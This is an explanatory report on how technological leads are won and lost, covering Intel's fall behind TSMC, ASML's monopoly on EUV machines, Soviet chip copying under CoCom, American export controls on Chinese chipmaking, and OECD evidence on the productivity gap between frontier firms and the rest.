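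Once the whole industry was on a two-year cycle, Intel pulled away from its main rival in processors, AMD. AMD first sold processors made on a new node about five months after Intel at 250 nm and 180 nm, a year after at 65 nm and 45 nm, and 17 months after at 32 nm. The density ratio also grew. In 2008 AMD agreed to spin off its factories as GlobalFoundries, with money from Abu Dhabi.

AMD probably lacked money more than access to technology. Pillai, in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, attributes the acceleration of the 1990s to chipmaking equipment companies, which supplied both Intel and AMD. Pillai also finds that smaller transistors became less useful. Processor performance grew by about 50% a year in the 1990s but only 23% a year from 2001 to 2008, because the chips ran too hot and designers could no longer turn extra transistors into speed as efficiently.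 In the early 2000s, AMD won market share with a better design, despite its older manufacturing.

The faster cycle also made it harder for smaller firms to keep up. Flamm recalls a rule of thumb at SEMATECH that a factory was worth upgrading at most twice before it closed. A factory could therefore make three generations of chips, lasting about nine years on the old cycle and six on the new one, so firms had only two-thirds as long to recover the rising cost of a factory.

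WikiChip's counts start too late to show whether more firms dropped out when the cycle shortened. They do show that the number of firms at the frontier kept falling after the cycle slowed in 2014, so rising costs would have reduced that number even if the cycle had never shortened.

### How Intel lost its lead

In 2012 Intel was the first to sell processors with three-dimensional transistors, which leak less current than flat ones. TSMC's customers did not have three-dimensional transistors in mass-market products until the iPhone released in September 2015.

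| Comparable step | Intel's first products | TSMC's first mass-market products | Intel's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional transistors (Intel 22 nm, TSMC 16 nm) | April 2012 | September 2015 | 41 months ahead |
| Intel 10 nm, TSMC 7 nm | about September 2019 | September 2018 | about 12 months behind |
| Intel 7 nm (renamed Intel 4), TSMC 5 nm | December 2023 | October 2020 | 38 months behind |

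Intel had planned to introduce its 10 nm node in 2016. In 2015 it postponed the node to the second half of 2017, and later to 2018. It shipped a few chips that year but did not ship large numbers until 2019, five years after its 14 nm node.

The main cause was an overambitious design. Intel tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into a given area, when a normal node would have doubled the number. Its machines used 193 nm light, a wavelength too long to print such fine lines in one pass, so Intel had to print the most detailed layers in several passes. Each pass could introduce errors, and too many chips were faulty. TSMC took smaller steps. By Flamm's account, the industry considered TSMC's 10 nm node of 2017 about half a node ahead of Intel's 14 nm, and TSMC followed it with 7 nm a year later.

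Intel was also slow to adopt extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print fine lines in fewer passes. Samsung began making chips with it in 2018 and TSMC in 2019, but Intel did not do so in volume until 2023. This delay helps explain why Intel's lag grew from one year to three after it lost the lead. It does not explain the loss itself, because TSMC's first 7 nm chips were also made without EUV.

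In the leapfrogging model of Brezis and colleagues, a leader falls behind by staying with a technique it knows well. The model fits Intel's approach to lithography but not its 10 nm node, where Intel attempted more than its rivals did.

TSMC also had more chips to make. American Affairs estimates that Intel sold 300 to 400 million processors a year at its peak in 2014 and 190 to 230 million in 2023. By then, a single large factory could have made about 262 million a year. Phone makers have sold more than a billion smartphones a year since 2013, but Intel had turned down Apple's request for an iPhone chip. Apple moved its phone chips to TSMC in 2014 and became a reliable first customer for new nodes. TSMC could combine Apple's orders with those of Qualcomm, Nvidia and many others to fill factories that none of them could have filled alone.

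Phone chips are also a good product for a new node because they are small. If faults occur at random and average one per two square centimetres of silicon, about 61% of one-square-centimetre chips will have no faults, compared with 14% of four-square-centimetre chips. TSMC could therefore sell a good share of its early output while it learned to reduce faults, much as memory makers did. Intel could start a new node with small laptop chips, but its most profitable server chips were much larger.

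Intel tried to become a foundry in 2013 and gave up in 2018, having attracted few customers. When it tried again in 2021, potential customers had reason to worry that it would put its own chips first or learn their plans. TSMC designs no chips of its own, so it doesn't have this problem.

The foundries also helped AMD recover and overtake Intel in manufacturing technology. In July 2019, a decade after giving up its factories, AMD began selling desktop processors that TSMC made at 7 nm, while Intel's stayed at 14 nm until late 2021. By April 2024 Intel itself was buying about 30% of its silicon from outside suppliers, mainly TSMC, including the silicon for its most advanced chips.

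### Why one company makes every EUV machine

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, which are about the size of a school bus and sell for $250 million to $400 million each, according to American Affairs' *How Intel’s Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*. In each machine, a laser vaporizes drops of molten tin to produce EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses.

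Much of the early research on EUV lithography took place in the United States, where Intel and other companies formed a consortium with government laboratories in 1997. ASML joined and in 2001 bought the leading American lithography company, Silicon Valley Group. American officials were less willing to share the research with ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, and both companies eventually gave up on EUV. ASML then spent more than a decade making the light bright enough for mass production and bought the company that made the light source.

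In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung, all customers of ASML, bought shares in the company and promised it about €1.4 billion for research, of which Intel contributed roughly 60%. A second supplier would have to repeat this work for a market of only a few dozen machines a year, most of which go to the same few customers.

Because ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, its customers differ less from one another. Intel paid the most towards the research but could not keep the machines from its rivals, which used them in production first. When Intel later decided to use EUV, it could buy the machines too, and in late 2023 it received the first machine of an improved version. But owning the same machines does not guarantee the same results. Samsung adopted EUV before TSMC and started 3 nm production in 2022, six months ahead of it, but too many of Samsung's chips were faulty.

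The single supplier is a barrier for everyone else, because a newcomer has nowhere else to buy the machines and needs an export licence from the Dutch government, which has kept the machines out of China. Firms that fall behind also get less help than they used to. The industry once published a shared plan for equipment makers and chipmakers, listing what each coming node would require. This planning collapsed after 2010 because the few firms still at the frontier had no reason to coordinate with those that had fallen behind.

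### The three firms in late 2026

TSMC, Intel and Samsung all began volume production of 2 nm-class chips in 2025, but TSMC is clearly ahead.

| | TSMC | Intel | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current node | N2 | 18A | SF2 |
| Million transistors per square millimetre | 313 | 238 | 231 |
| Estimated share of chips that work | 65–75% | 55–65% | 40–50% |
| Target for 1.4 nm-class production | 2028 | 2028 | 2029 |

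The densities and the shares of working chips come from 陳 (2026), in *三雄爭霸*. The shares are rough, since firms rarely publish them. By 陳's figures, TSMC's node is about a third denser than Intel's, although American Affairs wrote in 2025 that Intel's was denser. Intel was the first to move the power wiring to the back of the chip, which TSMC plans to do in the next version of its node.

The targets for TSMC and Samsung come from 권 (2026), *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁*. Intel's target is doubtful, because the headline of Chang's (2026) analysis, *TSMC's 2nm lead widens, Intel 14A slips beyond 2030*, puts 14A at least two years later than Intel does. Intel's delays at 10 nm are a reason to take the later date seriously.

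Rising costs have protected these three firms from newcomers, and no other firm has joined them at the frontier since 2016. The most serious attempt is by Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 that aims to make 2 nm chips from 2027 and has needed more than ¥1.7 trillion of government support. But high costs did not protect Intel from TSMC. Between 2012 and 2023, Intel went from more than three years ahead of TSMC to more than three years behind. All three firms could afford the next node and buy the same machines, so one badly planned node was enough to change their ranking.

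The same could happen to TSMC, which makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips and cannot meet demand. Prices for advanced wafers have risen by about 30% in two years (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 美 테일러로 파운드리 승부수…인텔과 맞불*). Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung as a manufacturer (Lee, 2026, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*). Samsung expects to win more than twice as many 2 nm projects this year as last.

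Intel's foundry business is in a weaker position. It lost $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $5.8 billion, most of which came from Intel itself. But Intel raised $20 billion from investors in August, and the American government, which wants an advanced American chipmaker, holds about a tenth of Intel's shares.

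## Copying chips under export controls: the Soviet Union and China

The Dutch government does not let ASML sell its best chipmaking machines to China's SMIC, and Soviet chipmakers faced wider restrictions during the Cold War. The Soviet Union tried to catch up by copying finished chips and computers. China designs its own chips but has to copy the machines that make them.

### The Soviet decision to copy

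Soviet engineers designed capable computers in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1962 the government made Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow, its centre for microelectronics, at the urging of two American engineers who had spied for the Soviet Union. According to the historian Chris Miller, a Soviet student then brought home an early Texas Instruments chip, and the official in charge of the industry ordered an exact copy to be made within three months.

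At the end of the 1960s the government extended this policy to mainframes, the large computers that ran banks, factories and ministries. The Soviet Union and its allies modelled the Ryad-1 family on IBM's System/360 and the Ryad-2 family on its System/370. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) called this a low-risk decision, because it saved much of the cost of research and most of the cost of writing software. The Soviet bloc was using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978.

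To copy a chip, engineers removed its casing, photographed the circuit layer by layer and redrew the patterns. The photographs showed the design but not the temperatures, timings and chemicals needed to make the chip. Soviet engineers therefore had to adapt American designs to their own manufacturing processes.

### CoCom and technical espionage

The United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949, and Japan joined in 1952. Its members met in Paris and agreed on lists of restricted weapons, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc generally needed the consent of all the others. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone, so each government enforced the lists through its own laws. The members dissolved it in 1994.

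According to the CIA, the Soviet Union got Western technology through legal purchases, visits by scientists and students, illegal diversion of goods from approved buyers, and spying. The agency's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) called the effort a "massive, well-organized campaign". Much of the evidence came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents in the early 1980s. They showed that Soviet industry requested foreign technology and the KGB tried to obtain it. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reported that the CIA expected the Soviet Union to seek complete processes and equipment for making chips.

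### A lag that did not shrink

The CIA estimated the Soviet lag in late 1984 by comparing the dates when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products.

| Technology | American lead in years |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 |
| Minicomputers | 4 to 6 |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |

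Dates of first delivery understate the lag of a country that makes few units of a product or makes them badly. When the CIA accounted for quantity, quality and cost, its estimate of the Soviet lag in mainframes grew by about four years. A 1983 American intelligence estimate, in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology about five years behind in general and as much as 15 years behind in some areas of computing.

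The Soviet lag had hardly changed. Ryad-1 and Ryad-2 each arrived seven to eight years after the IBM computers they copied, and the CIA expected the American lead to grow slightly during the rest of the 1980s. This is close to Nelson and Phelps's first model, in which the delay is fixed. Because the capacity of the largest memory chips was growing by about 62% a year, a lag of three to five years meant that the best American chips held about 4 to 11 times as much data as the best Soviet ones.

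### Why stolen designs were not enough

A Soviet team could start copying a chip only once it had the original, and the copies the CIA dated appeared four to seven years after the American versions. Memory makers introduced a new generation about every three years, so a copy was usually out of date when production began.

The Soviet Union had trouble producing computer memory even in a factory it bought whole from a Japanese firm. The firm built the plant at Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, which stores data magnetically on coated wires, and handed it over in December 1976, the year the firm stopped making such memory itself. The plant could in principle produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of capacity. In its report, the CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

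Soviet factories also made too few chips to learn quickly. Firms outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a thousandth and a hundredth of that. At the learning rate Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips, a factory with a hundredth of its rival's experience would spend more than four times as much to make each chip. American manufacturers said that large production runs quickly showed them which steps caused most faults.

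The planned economy slowed both the Soviet projects that copied foreign designs and the more original ones. Design institutes worked apart from factories, secrecy led teams to duplicate each other's work, and managers had little to gain from risking their production quotas on something new. Some Soviet engineers later blamed the lag on the decision to copy, because it took people and money away from domestic designs, but the more original projects were late too. Designers in Moscow were discussing their Elbrus-2 supercomputer by 1977 and had not produced one by September 1983.

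Submarine propellers show how a follower can have the right information but lack the tools. An American spy ring led by John Walker helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s Toshiba's machine-tool company sold the Soviet Union suitable machines, and Norway's Kongsberg sold it the controls for them, in breach of CoCom's rules.

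### Has imitation become harder?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Gilli and Gilli use the propellers as evidence that weapons have become harder to imitate as they have grown more complex. In their view, copying saves time and money only if the follower already has the laboratories, factories and skilled people to use what it learns, and if the leader's know-how spreads easily. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Engineers learn to make so many parts work together largely by trial and error, and they cannot write down everything they learn. The United States itself needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

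Gilli and Gilli's main evidence is a comparison between German battleships and Chinese fighters. Germany matched HMS Dreadnought within three to five years, although it had been building modern warships for little more than a decade. At Jutland, 2.3% of German shells hit, compared with 2.45% of British ones. China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters, and it obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. Yet the J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged it still inferior, especially in its engines.

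The comparison has weaknesses. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial countries, with better armour steel than Britain's, while China in the 1990s was poor and could build only old Soviet types of fighter. Germany's industry may have helped it more than the simplicity of battleships did. The F-22 also took about 20 years to develop, roughly as long as the J-20, whereas Britain designed and built Dreadnought in about two. So the evidence shows that advanced weapons now take everyone much longer to develop and that spying did not give China a shortcut. It does not show that copying has become slower relative to inventing. China has since fitted its own engines to the J-20 and built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s.

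Samsung's trouble with the same EUV machines that TSMC uses suggests that the argument about unwritten skill fits chipmaking well. Gilli and Gilli also argue that a country can no longer use its civilian industry to catch up in weapons, because the two now have little in common. But that obstacle is much smaller in chips, where most demand is civilian.

### American controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the American government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended these rules, and the bureau has changed them repeatedly since.

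| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule |
| December 2024 | More chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory added |
| January 2026 | Some AI chips made eligible for case-by-case approval |
| November 2026 | New limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies |

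In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also applied controls to some equipment made outside the United States. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the controls by ending the presumption that officials would refuse a licence for chips such as Nvidia's H200. One condition caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships for use in the United States.

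The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which is small for a modern data centre. The rule also requires licences for most advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China. It formally repeals most of a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government had never enforced.

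No body like CoCom coordinates these controls. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own limits on equipment in 2023, but the Dutch still let ASML sell China some older machines, immersion models that print with 193 nm deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water.

### What SMIC and Huawei can make

In 2022 SMIC sold almost nothing more advanced than 10 nm, apart from a cryptocurrency-mining chip that Wong and Plummer mention. In August 2023 Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, began selling a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. TSMC's first mass-market 7 nm chips had appeared in September 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind. SMIC made its processor without EUV, as TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips.

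The lag has since grown. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that SMIC's newer N+3 process is denser but still belongs to the 7 nm class, and that the Kirin 9030 is much less energy-efficient than its foreign rivals. TSMC's 5 nm chips went on sale in October 2020, and SMIC still had not matched them by July 2026, almost six years later. TSMC was at SMIC's 2026 level about six to eight years earlier. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in December 2024 that the ban on EUV would leave China 10 to 15 years behind.

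Yield, the share of chips that work, is much less certain. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that yield was close to 40% for Huawei's AI chips, about twice the level a year earlier. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though some private estimates were several times higher. Huawei's sales also overstate what SMIC could make, because TSMC had produced a large number of the processors for an intermediary without knowing they were for Huawei.

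Those figures are now old, and Huawei has been speeding up. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei expects its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, in early 2027, three quarters ahead of its original plan.

### Chinese lithography machines

Lithography is the main obstacle to Chinese chipmaking. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China started producing its own immersion lithography machines in 2026. But James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts the target at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Chinese firms sell far more equipment for etching and deposition, the steps that remove and add material.

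Even the Chinese lithography machines depend on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the leading model uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. If SMIC came to rely on this model, China would still need a way to get the lenses.

China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it has not made any chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped build it in Shenzhen, and that the government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028. People close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Jo (2026) is similarly cautious in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

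### Do the controls preserve the lead?

SMIC's growing lag suggests that restricting equipment works. The Dutch government stopped ASML from delivering an EUV machine to SMIC in 2019, and that decision probably explains more of the lag than the American rules of 2022 do. The controls on AI chips are too recent, and have changed too often, for anyone to separate their effect from that of the equipment controls.

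Critics think controls speed up the development of domestic substitutes. ASML makes this argument against the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would press allies to adopt American limits on equipment. Allies would have 150 days to do so, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). If they refused, the United States could act alone to stop ASML from selling immersion machines to China or servicing those already there. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. In late November the bill was still under negotiation, and the Dutch government and members of parliament opposed it, according to 凤凰网.

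British machine makers made the same complaint about their own export ban in the 1820s. Like them, ASML has an obvious interest, since China provides about 20% of its sales this year. Juhász's study of the Napoleonic blockade gives the argument some support, because French spinners became more competitive while protected from British yarn. Chinese toolmakers now have similar protection, and Huawei is funding them and pressing SMIC to use their machines. But the controls that help Chinese toolmakers also keep the best equipment from Chinese chipmakers, whereas French spinners could still get spinning machines during the blockade.

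Substitution would probably continue without the controls, since China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run Global Times, cites industry observers who consider the trend irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its rules. If they are right, relaxing the rules would not win back the whole Chinese market, and tightening them would not speed up substitution much. China can also replace many foreign machines with domestic ones and still fall further behind TSMC if the domestic machines are worse.

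### What China has that the Soviet Union lacked

China has a large commercial market for chips. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 91% of it came from China. Most of SMIC's chips are not advanced, but orders from phone makers and other customers keep its production steady, which Soviet factories lacked. Customers who cannot buy the best foreign AI chips also have a reason to accept Huawei's while the company improves them.

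China can also hire engineers who have done the work before. Liang Mong-song, one of SMIC's two chief executives, had been a senior engineer at TSMC and then helped Samsung catch up with it. Soviet engineers could rarely work for Western firms, so they had to figure out from samples and documents the kind of knowledge Liang gained on the job.

China has also had the advantage of ASML's older machines, which SMIC bought legally, with spare parts and maintenance, and used to make its 7 nm chips. The Soviet Union did buy some Western equipment, but CoCom blocked its access to much more of it. The MATCH Act would bring China closer to the Soviet Union's position.

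The frontier is also moving more slowly. TSMC's density rose from about 91 million transistors per square millimetre at 7 nm in 2018 to 313 million at 2 nm in 2025, or about 19% a year. So although SMIC is further behind in years than Soviet memory makers were, TSMC's best chips are only about three times as dense as SMIC's. Density understates the gap in AI chips, whose performance has also grown through better designs and faster memory. Huawei makes up for some of this by linking more chips together, which uses more electricity.

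## Leading and lagging firms since 2000

Almost every firm uses computers and software, but some have gained far more from them than others. In rich countries, the productivity gap between the most productive firms and the rest widened after 2000. Economists have documented this divergence well but disagree about its cause. It is also hard to use as a test of how faster technological change affects a leader's advantage, because overall productivity growth had slowed.

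### The top 5% and the rest

In *The Best versus the Rest*, Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2019) studied company accounts for 1997 to 2014 from Orbis, a commercial database, covering 24 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They left out farming and finance and kept firms that had more than 20 employees on average. In each industry and year, they ranked the firms of all 24 countries together by productivity and called the top 5% the global frontier. That was about 80 firms in a typical industry and 400 to 500 in retailing or construction. Orbis has added smaller and probably weaker firms over time, so they fixed the number of frontier firms in each industry to keep these additions from lowering the frontier's average.

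Their simplest measure is labour productivity, which is the value a firm adds to the goods and services it buys, divided by its number of employees.

| 2001 to 2013 | Growth per year, frontier firms | Growth per year, other firms | Rise in the ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8% | 0.6% | 30% |
| Services | 3.6% | 0.4% | 47% |

By 2013, frontier manufacturers produced about 3.6 times as much per worker as other manufacturers, which implies a ratio of about 2.8 in 2001. The absolute gap grew by almost 60% between 2001 and 2013. An average manufacturer would need more than 200 years to reach the frontier's 2013 level if its output per worker grew 0.6% a year, so the time lag is not a very informative measure here.

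The OECD's *The best versus the rest*, a longer version of the study, reports that labour productivity grew by 4 to 5% a year at frontier firms until 2007 and by about 1% at other firms. After the financial crisis, growth slowed to about 1% a year at frontier firms and stopped at the others. Three-quarters of the gap that had opened by 2013 was already there in 2007, so the gap widened fastest while frontier productivity was growing fastest.

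The divergence also varied widely by industry. On a broader measure of productivity that accounts for capital, the gap widened by about 2% a year in manufacturing, 3% in services generally and 6% in data services, the industry that includes web portals and data hosting. Even among the leading firms in data services, labour productivity grew 3.4 percentage points a year faster in the top 2% than in the rest of the top 5%.

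### What capital and prices explain

A firm's workers may produce more only because they have more equipment. Multi-factor productivity, or MFP, is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. In manufacturing, the other firms added capital per worker slightly faster than frontier firms did, so the whole divergence in output per worker came from MFP. In services, frontier firms also added capital per worker faster than the others, but MFP accounted for more of the divergence before the crisis.

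The capital figures come from balance sheets, which leave out most spending on brands, staff training and ways of organising work. If frontier firms spent more on these than other firms, some of the gap in multifactor productivity reflects that unrecorded investment.

Prices are a harder problem. Orbis contains a steelmaker's revenue but not its tons of steel, so a firm that raises its prices looks more productive. Andrews and colleagues tried to correct for this by using wages to estimate each firm's markup, which is its price divided by the cost of making one more unit. If 1% more staff would raise output by 0.7%, a firm with no power over prices keeps hiring until wages take 70% of its value added. If wages take only half, the firm has stopped hiring early to keep its price up, and its markup is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4.

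With this correction, rising markups explained none of the divergence in manufacturing. In services they explained about a third of it before the crisis, but most of the rise in markups then reversed. The OECD economists think the rest of the divergence is probably in technology, if technology includes management and know-how.

The correction could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that firms can change their workforce freely, which is doubtful in countries with strict employment law. However, using purchases of materials instead gave similar results in 18 countries where this was possible. The correction also assumes that labour contributes equally in all firms in an industry. If a leading firm replaces clerks with software, its wage share falls, and the method counts this as a higher markup even if the firm charges no more than before.

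### A frontier whose members keep changing

Andrews and colleagues chose the top 5% afresh each year, so the frontier's growth rate does not describe the growth of any particular firms. The group's membership changes as some firms slip and others have a very good year.

Luck can widen the measured productivity gap between the top firms and the rest even when no firm has a lasting lead. If a different five of 100 equally productive firms get a lucky order each year that raises their productivity by half, the top five will always be 50% ahead of the others. If the lucky orders become larger, the gap will widen, although no firm has learned anything. The economists checked for this by averaging each firm's productivity over three years, and the divergence remained.

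Turnover at the frontier was high but falling. In services, 33% of frontier firms in 2001 to 2003 had been at the frontier two years earlier, compared with 43% in 2011 to 2013. The share that had been at least in the top fifth two years earlier rose from 50% to 63%. At the end of the period, more than half of frontier firms still lost their position within two years. These leads are far less durable than Samsung's in memory chips or TSMC's in logic chips, and a wider lead for the best firms does not show that the same firms will stay ahead.

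### What the database leaves out

Orbis underrepresents small firms, and most of its American firms are publicly listed. The OECD's own review, *Coverage and representativeness of Orbis data*, recommends the database for studying top performers and averages, but advises against using it to study weak firms, the full range of firms, or entry and exit. This is fairly reassuring about the findings on the frontier, but less so about the further claim by Andrews and colleagues that fewer young firms were appearing and more unprofitable old ones were surviving.

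*How to Construct Nationally Representative Firm Level Data* (Kalemli-Ozcan, Sorensen and colleagues, 2015) showed that careful researchers can build Orbis samples that match official statistics for European countries. Such samples need many small firms, but Andrews and colleagues dropped firms with 20 employees or fewer.

National statistical offices have much fuller records, and these generally confirm that firms have grown further apart. Ryan Decker and his co-authors found this in American census data, and others found it in France and Britain. How firms grew apart is less settled. When OECD economists compared official records from 16 countries, they found that the gap had grown mainly because the weakest firms fell behind the middle. The top firms pulled away from the middle only in services. The finding that leading manufacturers pulled away may therefore depend on which firms Orbis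 covers, or on comparing firms across countries instead of within them.

*Last but Not Least* (Berlingieri, 2024) studied the weakest firms in 13 countries using official records. It found that barriers to the spread of digital technology and knowledge slowed their catch-up with stronger firms.

### Why catch-up slowed

Andrews and colleagues found that firms further behind the frontier improved faster, as most theories of growth predict. But the extra growth from being a given distance behind fell by almost 30% between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, mostly before 2008.

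This number corresponds to c, the rate of copying in Nelson and Phelps's second model, where the ratio settles at 1 + g/c. If c falls by 30% and the frontier's growth rate g stays the same, a ratio of 2.8 rises to about 3.6, as it did in manufacturing. The close match is partly luck, since the model would take many years to reach its new ratio. But the calculation shows that slower copying could have produced a divergence of this size without faster growth at the frontier.

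There are several explanations for the slowdown, and they overlap.

In digital markets, the leading firm may win most of the sales. Supplying a program or web service to another customer costs almost nothing, so the best provider can serve everyone, and some services become more useful as more people join. Consistent with this explanation, sales by the top 2% of firms grew twice as fast in information and communication services as in other services. But the explanation accounts for a growing gap in sales better than a growing gap in productivity, and it applies poorly to law firms and builders.

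The economist James Bessen emphasises software that large firms write for their own use, such as a retailer's system for tracking stock. Rivals cannot buy these systems, and few can afford to build them. Bessen found that the largest firms gained a bigger share of sales in American industries whose firms invested more in their own software. He also found that firms at the top of their industries have become much less likely to lose their position since about 2000.

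Maarten De Ridder put a similar idea into a model of growth. Software and other intangible assets raise a firm's fixed costs but reduce the cost of each extra unit. For example, one firm might spend 100 on software and then 5 per unit, while its rival spends 20 and then 10 per unit. At 10 units the rival is cheaper, with total costs of 120 against 150. At 100 units the first firm's costs are 600 and the rival's are 1,020. A newcomer with a better product must also overcome the leader's lower costs, so fewer newcomers find it worthwhile to innovate. In the model, productivity rises quickly while the efficient firms expand and then slows, which fits the timing of the boom around 2000 and the slump that followed.

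Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates think that knowledge has spread more slowly. They built a model in which leaders and followers compete in each industry, and tested whether lower taxes on profits, larger research subsidies, higher costs of entry or slower diffusion of knowledge could reproduce the main changes in American business since 1980. Slower diffusion reproduced them best by a wide margin. They also note that the firms with the largest stocks of patents have received a growing share of new ones. In their model, a leader whose position is secure has less reason to innovate, so slower copying eventually slows innovation at the frontier as well. The weakness of their argument is that they infer the decline in diffusion largely from its supposed effects. Costly private software would be one reason for such a decline, so Bessen's explanation may be a special case of theirs.

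### Would more competition have helped?

Of the possible explanations, the OECD economists tested weak competition policy most directly. They used the OECD's ratings of how much each country's rules restrict competition in ten service industries, including telecommunications, retailing, and legal and accounting services. Productivity gaps grew more where governments had done less to loosen such rules.

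In legal and accounting services, the gap in MFP grew by 3.8% a year. The economists estimate that it would have grown by 1.7 percentage points less a year if governments had reformed the two professions as quickly as they reformed telecommunications. Across the industries they examined, such reforms might have prevented up to half of the gap's growth.

Governments might have reformed industries because of how they were performing, which would distort the comparison. The economists therefore also estimated the effect using the part of each reform that they could predict from reforms in other countries and from how strict the rules had been at the start. This estimate was larger but less precise. When they also corrected for markups, it was not always statistically significant, so reform may have worked partly by lowering the leaders' prices rather than by helping other firms learn.

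The estimate of one half is probably too high to guide policy. Telephone companies got mobile networks and the internet in the same years as new rules, and nothing comparable happened to accountants. The ratings also do not cover data services, where the divergence was widest, so restrictive rules of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

### Concentration and fast technical progress

This evidence does not show that faster change widened the gap. Productivity growth was slowing in most rich countries, and the OECD estimates that its members' annual potential growth fell by about one percentage point after the late 1990s. Industries in which the gap grew most also had weaker productivity overall. A 35% increase in the gap was associated with industry productivity about 3.5% lower, a large difference compared with the roughly 6% lost to the slowdown by 2007. If the gap had grown only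 because frontier firms sped up, these industries should have done better than others. For most of the economy, then, the period is an example of lagging firms copying leaders more slowly. Only a few sectors, chiefly data services, clearly had both a fast-moving frontier and a growing lead.

Better evidence on speed comes from a study of American industries by David Autor and four co-authors. They used census records for 1982 to 2012 and measured concentration by the largest firms' share of an industry's sales. Concentration rose in all six of the broad sectors they examined. In retailing, the four largest firms' average share rose from about 15% to 30%. Concentration rose more in industries with faster technical progress, whether measured by productivity or by patents per worker.

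One explanation is that customers have become better at comparing products, so a small advantage in quality or cost now wins more sales. If so, fast progress helps the leaders because they offer better or cheaper products. But the direction of causation is uncertain, because an industry's average productivity rises automatically when customers move to its most productive firms.

In earlier work, Autor and his co-authors found that concentration also rose more where new patents took longer to attract citations from later ones, which suggests that knowledge was spreading slowly. In Nelson and Phelps's terms, concentration grew most where g was high and where c was low.

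The finding on technical progress is harder to reconcile with the OECD's finding that industries with growing gaps did badly. Concentration measures sales while the OECD's gap measures productivity, and a few firms can win most of an industry's sales without being much more productive than the rest. The periods also differ. Matias Covarrubias, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon argue that concentration in the United States came with rising productivity and strong price competition in the 1990s, but with higher prices, less investment and slower productivity growth after 2000. If they are right, leading firms grew in the 1990s by being better than their rivals and stayed large after 2000 because others could not challenge them.

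### Which firms use AI

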